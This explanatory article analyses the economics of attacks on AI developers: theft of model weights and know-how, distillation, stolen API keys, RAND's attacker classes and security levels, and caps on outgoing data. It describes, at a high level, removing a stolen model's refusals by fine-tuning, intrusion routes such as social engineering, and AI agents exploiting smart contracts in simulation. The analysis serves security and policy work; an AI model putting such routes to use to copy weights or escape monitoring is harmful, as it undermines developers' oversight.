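# Economics of attacks on AI systems: theft, insider access and the cost of defence

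## What can be taken from an AI company, who wants it and why

The economics of attacks on AI systems is the study of what attackers spend to steal, copy or misuse AI models, what they gain, and how much defences change either. Attackers range from hobbyists with downloaded scripts to national intelligence agencies. Different attackers may want the model itself, the know-how behind it, an imitation trained on its answers, or use of the model without paying or without being monitored. Costs and gains differ so widely between these four that an estimate for one is a poor guide to the others.

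### Models, tokens, APIs and keys

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a plan, called the architecture, for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The developer finds the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until the predictions are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, says the file runs to terabytes for leading models.

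Models process text in tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one, and three English words come to about four tokens. Providers bill by the token.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most leading commercial models are closed. They stay on the provider's machines, and customers' programs send them requests through a paid interface called an API. Each request and its reply, together called an exchange, pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can log the exchange, refuse the request or close the account. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can usually spend the owner's money.

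### What each asset gives its holder

Weights are expensive to make but cheap to use. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for 15.6 trillion tokens, and that figure leaves out much of the spending on staff and infrastructure. A thief avoids all of these costs and needs only chips to run the model, engineers to deploy it, and the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

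A thief who runs a stolen copy of a model also escapes the developer's supervision, as Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's work on weights, explained in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). API monitoring doesn't cover a copy that runs elsewhere, and a short round of further training, or fine-tuning, can remove the refusals the developer trained in. The US telecommunications agency NTIA describes the same property in models whose developers publish the weights. Users can run these models on their own or rented machines without sharing data with the developer, which suits a hospital with private records but also makes misuse harder to see.

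How long stolen weights stay valuable depends on what they are used for. For commercial competition, they lose much of their value once a free model matches them, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is one measure of how quickly that happens. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that lag at four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open-weight model with the highest score on Epoch's composite index of benchmark results, then found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

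Edwards and Emberson use a lenient test of catching up, which an open model passes if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. When they required its central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, because outsiders can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Closed developers do not always release their best models, so the index misses some of the most tempting targets. Four months therefore looks like the low end. A reasonable estimate is roughly four to eight months for a model already on sale,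 and longer for one that the developer has kept back.

For someone who wants to do harm, it hardly matters that a stolen model will soon be outdated. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model can help its holder do something terrible, it is no comfort that the company has a better one a few months later.

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how used to build a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. They include improvements to training, cheap gains made after the main training run, and ways to make a finished model run faster or answer better (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). Stolen weights give a thief one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of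 its answers. A thief who obtained this method before publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have made each later model far more usable.

That only helps someone who can build models, which takes chips, data and engineers. Chips can be the main limit. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (July 2026) reported leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still held and chips translated directly into computing power, making up a 12.5-fold shortfall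 would take about 29 months of progress in methods. Stolen methods alone would close such a gap only if the thief's own methods were more than two years behind the victim's.

It is hard to predict how long an insight will give its holder an advantage, because the advantage ends when someone else finds a better method or discovers the same one independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some of these advantages last for weeks and others for years. A thief who lacks the means to use an insight can still sell it to someone better equipped.

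A competitor that can get neither a rival's weights nor its insights can train its own model on the outputs of the rival's model. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic argued, in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* (February 2026), that distilling a rival's model yields powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. Anthropic is an interested party, and how much distillation saves is an open question. Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, alarmed Washington in July 2026, and Transformer remarked that nobody knows how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

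The copier ends up with weights of its own to run, alter or publish. It needs a reasonable model to start from, chips for training, engineers, and enough access to collect the original's answers. The copy captures part of what the original could do on the day of copying, so a copier who wants to keep up has to copy again. If open-weight developers stay close to the leaders partly by distillation, a defence that stopped distillation would widen the four-month lag and make stolen weights worth more.

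Simply using the model requires the least from an attacker. Someone with a stolen key, a false account or a connection through an unauthorised reseller needs no chips or machine-learning staff, because the provider supplies both. The attacker also benefits as the provider improves the model. But the provider or the key's owner can cancel the key at any time, leaving the attacker with only the answers already collected. The provider's logging and refusals also still apply.

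### Who wants what

Criminals mostly want money. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that less capable attackers usually have a financial motive, though amusement is also surprisingly common. Access to a model suits criminals better than its weights do, because they can resell a stolen key or use it for fraud right away, whereas stolen weights require either a buyer or chips to run them on.

Competitors want to reach the leaders' level sooner and at lower cost, so they have reason to seek insights and use distillation. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. States have reason to want everything on the list, because they compete economically and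 also have military and intelligence uses for a model that no provider would knowingly support.

Other people want ordinary use of a model but can't afford the provider's price or live in a region where it does not sell, so they turn to resellers. According to Computer Weekly, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get past its access restrictions. OpenAI was complaining about firms that gather training data, but a programmer who only wants the model to write code could use the same sort of channel.

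By 2024 RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, when Meta was giving it to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers put Mistral's Miqu model online, and Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the uploader credit the company. Neither leaker seems to have been after money. But neither company was guarding the weights closely, so these cases are weak evidence of what a determined thief would want from a company that was.

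### Why a thief would seldom sell a stolen model openly

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that setting up a rival service with stolen weights would rarely pay, although the weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI on price. A thief might win customers with an unreleased model that beat everything on the market for its price, but Banerjee expects the victim to win them back by releasing its own best model.

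Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and its argument has a gap. A thief has no training costs to recover, so it could charge less than the developer and still make a profit if its running costs were below the developer's price, even if they were higher than the developer's running costs. The developer could respond by cutting its price, because its own running costs are low too. Free open-weight models put a firmer limit on what the thief can charge. A buyer can download one and pay only for the chips, so the stolen model earns a premium only for the months before open-weight models catch up.

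A private sale to another government avoids the public market. Banerjee guesses that a buyer might pay $100 million or more, but then doubts it for much the same reasons. Selling openly also risks exposure, because a developer can train a secret trigger phrase into its model and try it on any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. Discovery would harm a state's diplomatic relations and might lead developers to tighten security before a second theft.

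The stronger reasons for stealing weights don't involve selling anything. A state could remove a model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. It could also steal a model that the developer uses only internally. Banerjee imagines one that speeds up AI research fivefold, which would let a lagging country narrow the gap quickly. A private user with enough chips might want to run a capable model without anyone else keeping logs, and a believer in open software might publish the weights on principle. For thefts like these, the market price of a model, or of access to one, is a poor measure of what the thief gains.

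### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs them with five levels of security, one to stop each class. The definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, set rough upper limits on the operations in each class.

| Class | Typical attacker | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
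| OC1 | Hobbyist, or an untargeted attack by someone better | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional hacker acting opportunistically | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Major criminal group, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access |
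| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people in varied professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation of the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several rows. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Insiders have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but they are in the same class because they start with access and because a robust defence against them takes a comparable investment. Experts agreed fairly well about what the lower classes can do but disagreed about the top two. At the extremes, some told Nevo's team that standard industry practice would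 stop any state, while others said that no physically possible defence would.

The budgets cover the specific operation but not what the attacker already owns. That omission is large for states. RAND warns that a state's marginal cost, the extra it pays for one more attack, is much lower than the full cost of developing the capability, because the state can reuse the same tools many times. Even so, the ceilings are roughly consistent with national budgets. A hundred OC4 operations a year at $10 million each would cost $1 billion. The United States could afford that, since its Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, but North Korea, whose alleged cyber spending is between $400 million and $800 million, could not.

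An OC5 operation at its maximum budget would cost several times the reported cost of training GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. A state would spend that much to steal models in that price range only if it lacked the chips or time to train its own. At OC3's $1 million, theft looks worthwhile even with a low chance of success, but only for a thief who can use the stolen model, and most criminal groups cannot.

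Time matters as much as money. An OC4 operation can take a year, while Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months. By the time the operation ends, a free model may well match the one that was best when planning began. A state with commercial or strategic aims therefore does better to seek lasting access to whatever the company will have a year later, or insights that stay useful for longer, than to pursue one particular model.

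## How to set out an attacker's costs and returns

RAND's budgets show what each class of attacker could spend. Whether an attack is worth the money also depends on how likely it is to work and what a success would bring. A single formula combines these quantities:

*Expected return* = *N* × (*s* × *v* − *c*) − *F* − *p* × *L*

The attacker makes *N* attempts, each with a chance *s* of succeeding, and a success is worth *v*. Each attempt costs *c*, the marginal cost of one more query, message or target. *F* is the fixed cost, such as finding a software flaw and writing the tools to use it, which the attacker pays once regardless of the number of attempts. *p* is the chance of being caught, and *L* is the resulting loss, which might be years in prison or only a closed account. The result is an average over many attacks of the same kind, so any single attack may do much better or worse.

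*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version, in which the attacker's return is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an attack on it. This explains why criminals mostly go after popular software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so the fixed cost is spread over too few victims. The simpler version has no separate terms for failed attempts or the risk of being caught, both of which matter for attacks on AI companies.

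### The break-even success rate

One more attempt pays for itself when *s* × *v* is greater than *c*, or in other words when *s* is greater than *c* / *v*. That ratio is the break-even success rate. If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings $1,000, at least one attempt in a thousand must succeed. Below that rate, more attempts only deepen the loss. Above it, each attempt contributes *s* × *v* − *c* on average towards the fixed cost and the risk of being caught. The least number of attempts that covers everything is therefore

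*N* = (*F* + *p* × *L*) / (*s* × *v* − *c*)

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured several of these terms directly in October 2025, in a project run by Anthropic's fellows programme and MATS, a research training programme. They set AI agents to attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and ran every theft in a simulator. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, once each. It found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, and the scan cost $3,476 in API fees, or $1.22 a contract. The success rate was 0.070 per cent, slightly above the 0.066 per cent needed to break even.

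The surplus was $218, or less than 8 cents per contract. An attacker who had spent $10,000 on building the agent (an illustrative figure) would have to scan about 131,000 similar contracts to recover it. Only 2,849 of the 9.4 million contracts deployed on that blockchain in six months passed the team's filters, and the scan had already covered them all. Two successes are also too few to estimate *s* precisely. The scan would have lost about $2,300 if the agent had missed the larger flaw, which was worth about $2,500. That flaw alone could have brought in nearly $19,000 if the agent had found it in June, when the contract held more money.

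Returns vary between AI models and between sets of runs with the same model. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark, values AI agents' security work by the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. In its tests, an agent running DeepSeek-R1 used $115.36 of tokens and earned $125. An agent running OpenAI's o3 used $367.71 of tokens and earned nothing in one set of runs, but earned $1,350 for about the same outlay in another.

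The break-even condition can also be written from the defender's side. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacks become unprofitable once the defender blocks more than 1 − *c* / *v* of them. This threshold assumes that every attack succeeds unless the defender blocks it. For the contract scan it would be 99.93 per cent, but nearly all of the agent's attempts failed with nobody defending. How much a defence must block depends on how far the attacker already is above break-even, and preventing only 6 per cent of the successes, by value, would have turned the agent's profit into a loss.

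### One expensive target or many cheap ones

The table sets out two attacks with invented figures. In the first, a state-backed group breaks into one developer to copy a model's weights. It spends $7 million, within RAND's $10 million ceiling for an OC4 operation. In the second, a fraudster uses a model to write and send 100,000 personalised messages. The last four rows show the expected return when one term changes and the rest stay the same.

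| | One target: theft of weights | Many targets: fraud by message |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (*N*) | 1 | 100,000 |
| Chance of success (*s*) | 20% | 0.2% |
| Value of a success (*v*) | $50 million | $40 |
| Marginal cost (*c*) | $1 million | 3 cents |
| Fixed cost (*F*) | $6 million | $500 |
| Chance of being caught (*p*) | 30% | 1% |
| Loss if caught (*L*) | $5 million | $50,000 |
| Expected return | $1.5 million | $4,000 |
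| Return if *s* halves | −$3.5 million | $0 |
| Return if *c* doubles | $0.5 million | $1,000 |
| Return if *F* doubles | −$4.5 million | $3,500 |
| Return if *p* doubles | $0 | $3,500 |

For the theft of weights, *c* / *v* is only 2 per cent, but the group needs a 17 per cent chance of success because a single attempt has to cover the whole fixed cost and the whole risk. Doubling *F* hurts the group most, but the defender doesn't know how much of *F* the group has already paid. If $5 million of the $6 million went on tools built for earlier operations, the expected return is $6.5 million, and doubling the remaining $1 million reduces it by only $1 million. Halving the chance of success removes $5 million however much of *F* the group has already paid. Reducing *s* is therefore the safer choice against a well-equipped attacker with one target.

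Defenders often try to raise *F* by finding and fixing flaws before the attacker does. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) showed how little this may achieve in a large system. He imagined a program with a million flaws, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, and so has about a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's flaw. (Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10 per cent, ten times what his assumptions yield, but the correct figures strengthen his point.) Real testers probably overlap more than this, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Anderson suggested removing whole classes of flaws with a single fix, or making the security-critical part of the system small enough to search properly.

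Raising the fraudster's fixed cost is a weak defence. Doubling it raises the break-even point from 20,000 messages to 30,000, which the fraudster can meet by sending more. Doubling *c* raises the break-even point to 50,000, and if *c* reaches 8 cents, the fraud loses money at any scale. The defender should reduce the 5-cent margin on each message, by raising *c* or lowering *s*, or keep the number of messages below 20,000.

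Punishment can also reduce that margin if every message carries its own risk. If an attacker stands to lose $50,000, a one-in-a-million chance of being caught adds 5 cents to the expected cost of each message, which is the entire margin. The actual risk is low for much online crime. Anderson, Barton and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) that offenders and victims are usually in different countries, which gives the police less reason and less opportunity to act.

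The table holds the attacker's behaviour fixed, but real attackers adjust. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker who may at first respond to a better defence by trying harder, and who gives up only when the defence passes a threshold. A rise in attempts therefore does not prove that a defence is failing.

### Whose costs, and at what price

The formula includes only costs that the attacker pays. A thief with a stolen API key, for example, pays nothing for tokens. Similarly, in older kinds of cybercrime, criminals send spam through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and Anderson and colleagues note that the owners of those computers have paid for them.

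Who pays for a security failure also affects how well a system is defended. Anderson compared fraud at cash machines in several countries. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson's general rule was to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails. An analyst studying a stolen key therefore has to ask whether the customer or the provider bears the loss.

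Even for an attacker who pays, an analyst must choose which price to use. At the list price, the contract scan cost $1.22 per attempt, which gives a break-even success rate of 0.066 per cent. A 50 per cent discount would lower that rate to 0.033 per cent. A thief who uses a stolen key for a scan gives up the money they could have made by selling access. If they could resell it at a fifth of the list price (again an illustration), they would give up 24 cents per contract, and the break-even rate would be 0.013 per cent. The price is zero only for a key that the thief can't sell or would otherwise leave idle, and any success then covers the marginal cost. Whatever the thief paid to obtain the key goes into *F*.

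### The attacker's next best option

The value of a successful theft to a rational attacker can't exceed the cost of the cheapest alternative, whether that is training a model, buying access or downloading an open-weight model. Suppose the group in the first column of the table could adapt an open-weight model to do the same job for $10 million. A stolen copy would then save it $10 million, however much the job was worth. Lowering *v* from $50 million to $10 million turns an expected gain of $1.5 million into an expected loss of $6.5 million.

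The price of an alternative caps *v* only if the alternative does the same job. A developer without enough chips can't train a leading model at any price in the near term. An open-weight model may be free to download but arrive four to eight months later, in which case the stolen model is worth what the thief gains by having it that much sooner. No provider will knowingly sell unmonitored use of a model to someone who wants help with a weapon. If open-weight models aren't good enough either, that person has no alternative, and *v* can be as high as the weapon's value to them.

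An attacker's alternatives also include other attacks. Suppose intrusion would cost a competitor $7 million, and copying the model through its API would give the competitor most of the same benefit for $9 million. Security that raises the cost of intrusion to $20 million then adds only $2 million to what the competitor has to spend, because it will switch to copying. Estimates that treat each route separately therefore overstate what a single defence achieves.

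The same comparison applies to an attacker's choice of tools. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A conventional scanner cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords. A language model found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, but even the cheapest such models cost roughly $60 to $100 to run on the emails. They calculated that the language model was the better choice only if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A thief who could sell passwords for only 30 cents each should therefore choose the scanner, even though both tools might turn a profit.

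### The victim's loss and the attacker's gain

The figure for *v* should include only what the attacker takes in, but press reports usually give what the attack cost the victim. Anderson and colleagues distinguish criminal revenue, which is what the offender takes in; direct losses, which the victim suffers and which include time spent on repairs; indirect losses to society, for instance when people stop trusting online banking; and defence costs, which are what everyone spends on prevention. They found that criminal revenue was well below direct losses alone. They compare the cybercriminal to a thief who strips copper wire from a railway signal, earning a little cash and causing tens of thousands of pounds' worth of damage.

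Spam is the best-measured case, because researchers have infiltrated the networks that send it. The botnet behind a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, according to Anderson and colleagues, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on spam prevention. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brings in about $200 million worldwide, a ratio of 100 to 1. Including costs outside the United States would make the ratio higher still. Their revenue figure includes the sales of merchants who advertise through spam, which helps explain why it is so much larger than the botnet owners' earnings. Anyone estimating an attacker's gain therefore has to specify which participants the estimate covers.

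The pattern is similar across computer crime as a whole. Clayton (2020), one of the team behind the 2012 study, summarised its main figures as about 10 cents a person for purely online crimes, against roughly $100 a person for defence. The team repeated the study in 2019 and got much the same result, although *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* reports that about half of all property crime had moved online by then.

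The gap between the victim's loss and the thief's gain is harder to measure for stolen AI models, and the available figures are easy to misuse in the same way. If someone copied GPT-4's weights, for example, the model's reported training cost would not measure OpenAI's loss, because OpenAI would still have the weights. Nor would it measure the thief's gain, because the thief might have had a cheaper option. Estimates of the value of stolen know-how generally have a poor record. In 2011 Detica, part of the defence company BAE, told the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, with £21 billion of that borne by companies through espionage and the theft of business secrets. Anderson and colleagues report that experts and the press widely disbelieved the corporate figure.

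Suppose a thief uses a stolen key to run up a $10,000 bill at list prices and resells the access for $2,000. An analyst who counts the thief's gain as $10,000 will set the break-even success rate at a fifth of its true level, and so will expect attacks that would not be worth a thief's effort.

### Where estimates go wrong

Query costs are the easiest to find, and many estimates include nothing else. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on attackers who train a substitute model on a target's answers. They concentrated on 47 papers about image classifiers, which are far smaller than large language models. Researchers commonly measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it needs. But the attacker also needs images to send, has to train the substitute, and may do much better by starting from a pre-trained model or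 knowing the target's design. Two attacks with the same query count can therefore differ greatly in cost, and the review found that only a small fraction of published attacks could be compared fairly. The $3,476 for the contract scan leaves out similar items, such as pay for the engineer who built the agent, which could exceed the $218 surplus in a single day.

Known attacks are also a biased sample. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues ran ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had already robbed. Given up to eight tries at each contract, the models together broke 51 per cent and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. On contracts that nobody had picked out in advance, the success rate was two in 2,849. Xiao and colleagues warn that nobody can work out an attacker's profit from the 405 contracts, because all were known to be vulnerable. An analyst who estimates *s* from published breaches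 makes the same error, since failed attempts seldom make the news. The average value of a success is just as unreliable, because among the flaws that thieves exploited after the models' training data ended, two accounted for 92 per cent of the money.

Published cases also overstate *p* for patient attackers, because defenders are likely to notice the careless ones and those who attack in bulk. Anderson and colleagues found that official figures persistently overstated the number of separate offenders, when in fact a few gangs were behind many incidents. This matters for the choice of defence, because it is feasible to arrest a few gangs but not thousands of independent offenders.

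States need separate treatment because Carlini and colleagues model only attackers who want money. Anderson described the incentives of an intelligence chief whose staff have discovered a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would allow operations against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The chief gets credit for successful operations abroad and will probably never hear about foreign operations that succeed against Americans. The price of the flaw does not affect that decision, and a state may carry out a theft that would lose money for any criminal.

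States have limited skilled people and time, however, and even the most capable can mount few OC5 operations. Mounting one means giving up whatever else the same team could have done, which might be an operation against a rival's military. Security that forces a state to use an OC5 operation instead of an OC4 one can therefore deter an attack, even if the state could easily afford it.

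## What it costs to steal model weights, and what protection adds

The cost of stealing a model's weights depends mostly on the route the attacker takes. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 routes in nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using other people's credentials, defeating the system that checks credentials, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy. The other five are attacking AI software and models, gaining access to isolated networks and leaked signals, entering physically, tampering through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people.

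### How RAND rated the routes

RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including government security officials and senior security staff at leading AI companies. It asked them to estimate the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed by each route, then revised the answers over several rounds and in workshops. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. Three of the 38 rows show how much the routes differ.

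| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

An amateur has a fair chance of deceiving someone at an ordinary technology company. Bribery becomes realistic only at the level of an organised group. An air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, limits even a standard state operation to a score of 2, and only a top-priority operation is likely to get in. Isolating a network may therefore require the attacker to mount a class of operation whose budget ceiling is a hundred times as high.

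These scores are expert judgements, not measured prices or success rates. Most of the specialists commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND describes each score as a rough centre of their opinions. The specialists largely agreed about ordinary intrusion but disagreed widely about spies, physical entry, suppliers and side channels (signals such as timing or radio emissions that leak information from a working machine). The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific routes as likely to change very quickly.

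A cost estimate that uses the scores as the chance of success *s* has to allow for two of RAND's assumptions. First, RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores overstate an attacker's chances against a well-defended developer. Second, it counts an attack as a success if it completes one useful step towards the weights. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with an illustrative 70 per cent chance of success, the thief completes all three only 34 per cent of the time. A second independent way of taking each step, with the same chance of success, raises the figure to 75 per cent. This is why RAND warns that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

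Few actual prices are available. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also cites the breach of LastPass, a password storage company, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. A thief will try cheap routes like these first, so until the company closes them, expensive protection elsewhere doesn't raise the thief's costs.

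The table has nine routes that score 1 for the three lower classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the state classes, although RAND's text gives the number as eight. They include placing an agent on the staff through normal hiring, putting pressure on the company through its investors or partners, and an armed break-in. A company has to pay for defences against these nine routes only if it is worried about states.

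### What each security level adds

RAND built its security levels from these scores. It assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route the measure blocks, then adjusted the result with the specialists. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main additions | Burden on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login, software updates, access controls, a commercial cloud provider | Small; mostly standard products and settings |
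| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals (OC2) | The same basics applied everywhere, weights kept only on servers, logging of sensitive actions, outside reviews | Regular staff training, strict rules for remote work, security staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence | Slower access for researchers, constant testing by expert attackers, checks on every supplier |
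| SL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | Output limits enforced in hardware, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers | Much lost productivity and convenience, possibly redesigned data centres |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | Complete isolation of stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Security ahead of keeping the service running, probably government help |

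RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one security level to the next, but gives no prices. At SL1 and SL2, most of the money goes on products and security staff. From SL3 upwards, much of the burden is researchers' lost time. RAND's specialists disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface eases the conflict because it lets researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy the weights.

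Convenience matters because security rules that slow research can noticeably shrink a developer's lead over open-weight models, which may be only four to eight months. A hypothetical 10 per cent slowdown lasting a year would set the developer back about five weeks.

The highest level of security changes how staff work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed rules for this level, published on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from AI companies. The draft requires all machines that handle the weights to sit in sealed-off parts of the network, called weight enclaves, where nobody may write and run code interactively. Staff must test and cryptographically sign every program before it enters an enclave. The rooms that house the isolated network may not contain wireless devices, microphones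 or video conferencing. At least two people with the top clearance must be present in them at all times, and anyone without that clearance needs an escort.

The draft makes one large concession to speed. Outside the enclaves but within the isolated network, AI systems may run experiments that no human has fully reviewed, provided the experiments stay in confined environments. Enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network, and large transfers between them must use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules may make training across several sites infeasible.

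### What developers aim for, and the price of the top level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, partly because some of the equipment it needs did not exist. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore begin with whatever takes longest to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but say this does not imply endorsement.

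Developers' public commitments were much lower. According to an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Google DeepMind planned SL2 security even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 does not protect against insiders or criminal syndicates. OpenAI, according to IFP, had committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The essay dates from 2025 at the latest, and companies revise these policies. It is also not neutral, since it argues for a large government security programme and its authorship overlaps with that of RAND's security levels.

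Industry standards are still being developed. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed separate talks on the SL5 rules, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It adds that security features are cheaper to include from the start, and that some must be.

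IFP estimates that full-scale facilities at the highest security level would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run these sites jointly with companies, much like the US national laboratories. IFP does not break down the estimate, so it is unclear how much would go to security and how much to chips and buildings that a developer needs anyway. As an illustration, if security made up one-fifth of the cost of a $30 billion site, it would come to $6 billion, and if it made up one-twentieth, $1.5 billion. Even the full sum is modest compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that IAPS says data centre operators plan to invest each year. IFP suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These would be cheaper and could protect a model that was found to be dangerous after training.

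### A cap on outgoing data

The size of model weights helps the defender. A leading model fills terabytes, so it takes far longer to copy out of a network than a password or a design document. A developer can therefore limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The paper cites Anthropic (2025) and RAND among its sources for the idea.

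The time needed to transfer stolen weights is the file size divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a fast office connection, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days.

Copying the weights may take longer in practice, because the thief shares the cap with legitimate users. If replies to users take up 90 per cent of it, 1 gigabyte a day remains and the copy takes 1,000 days. The thief could go faster by crowding out users, but they would probably notice. If the developer keeps copies at ten sites with separate caps, a thief who can reach them all has ten channels to copy through.

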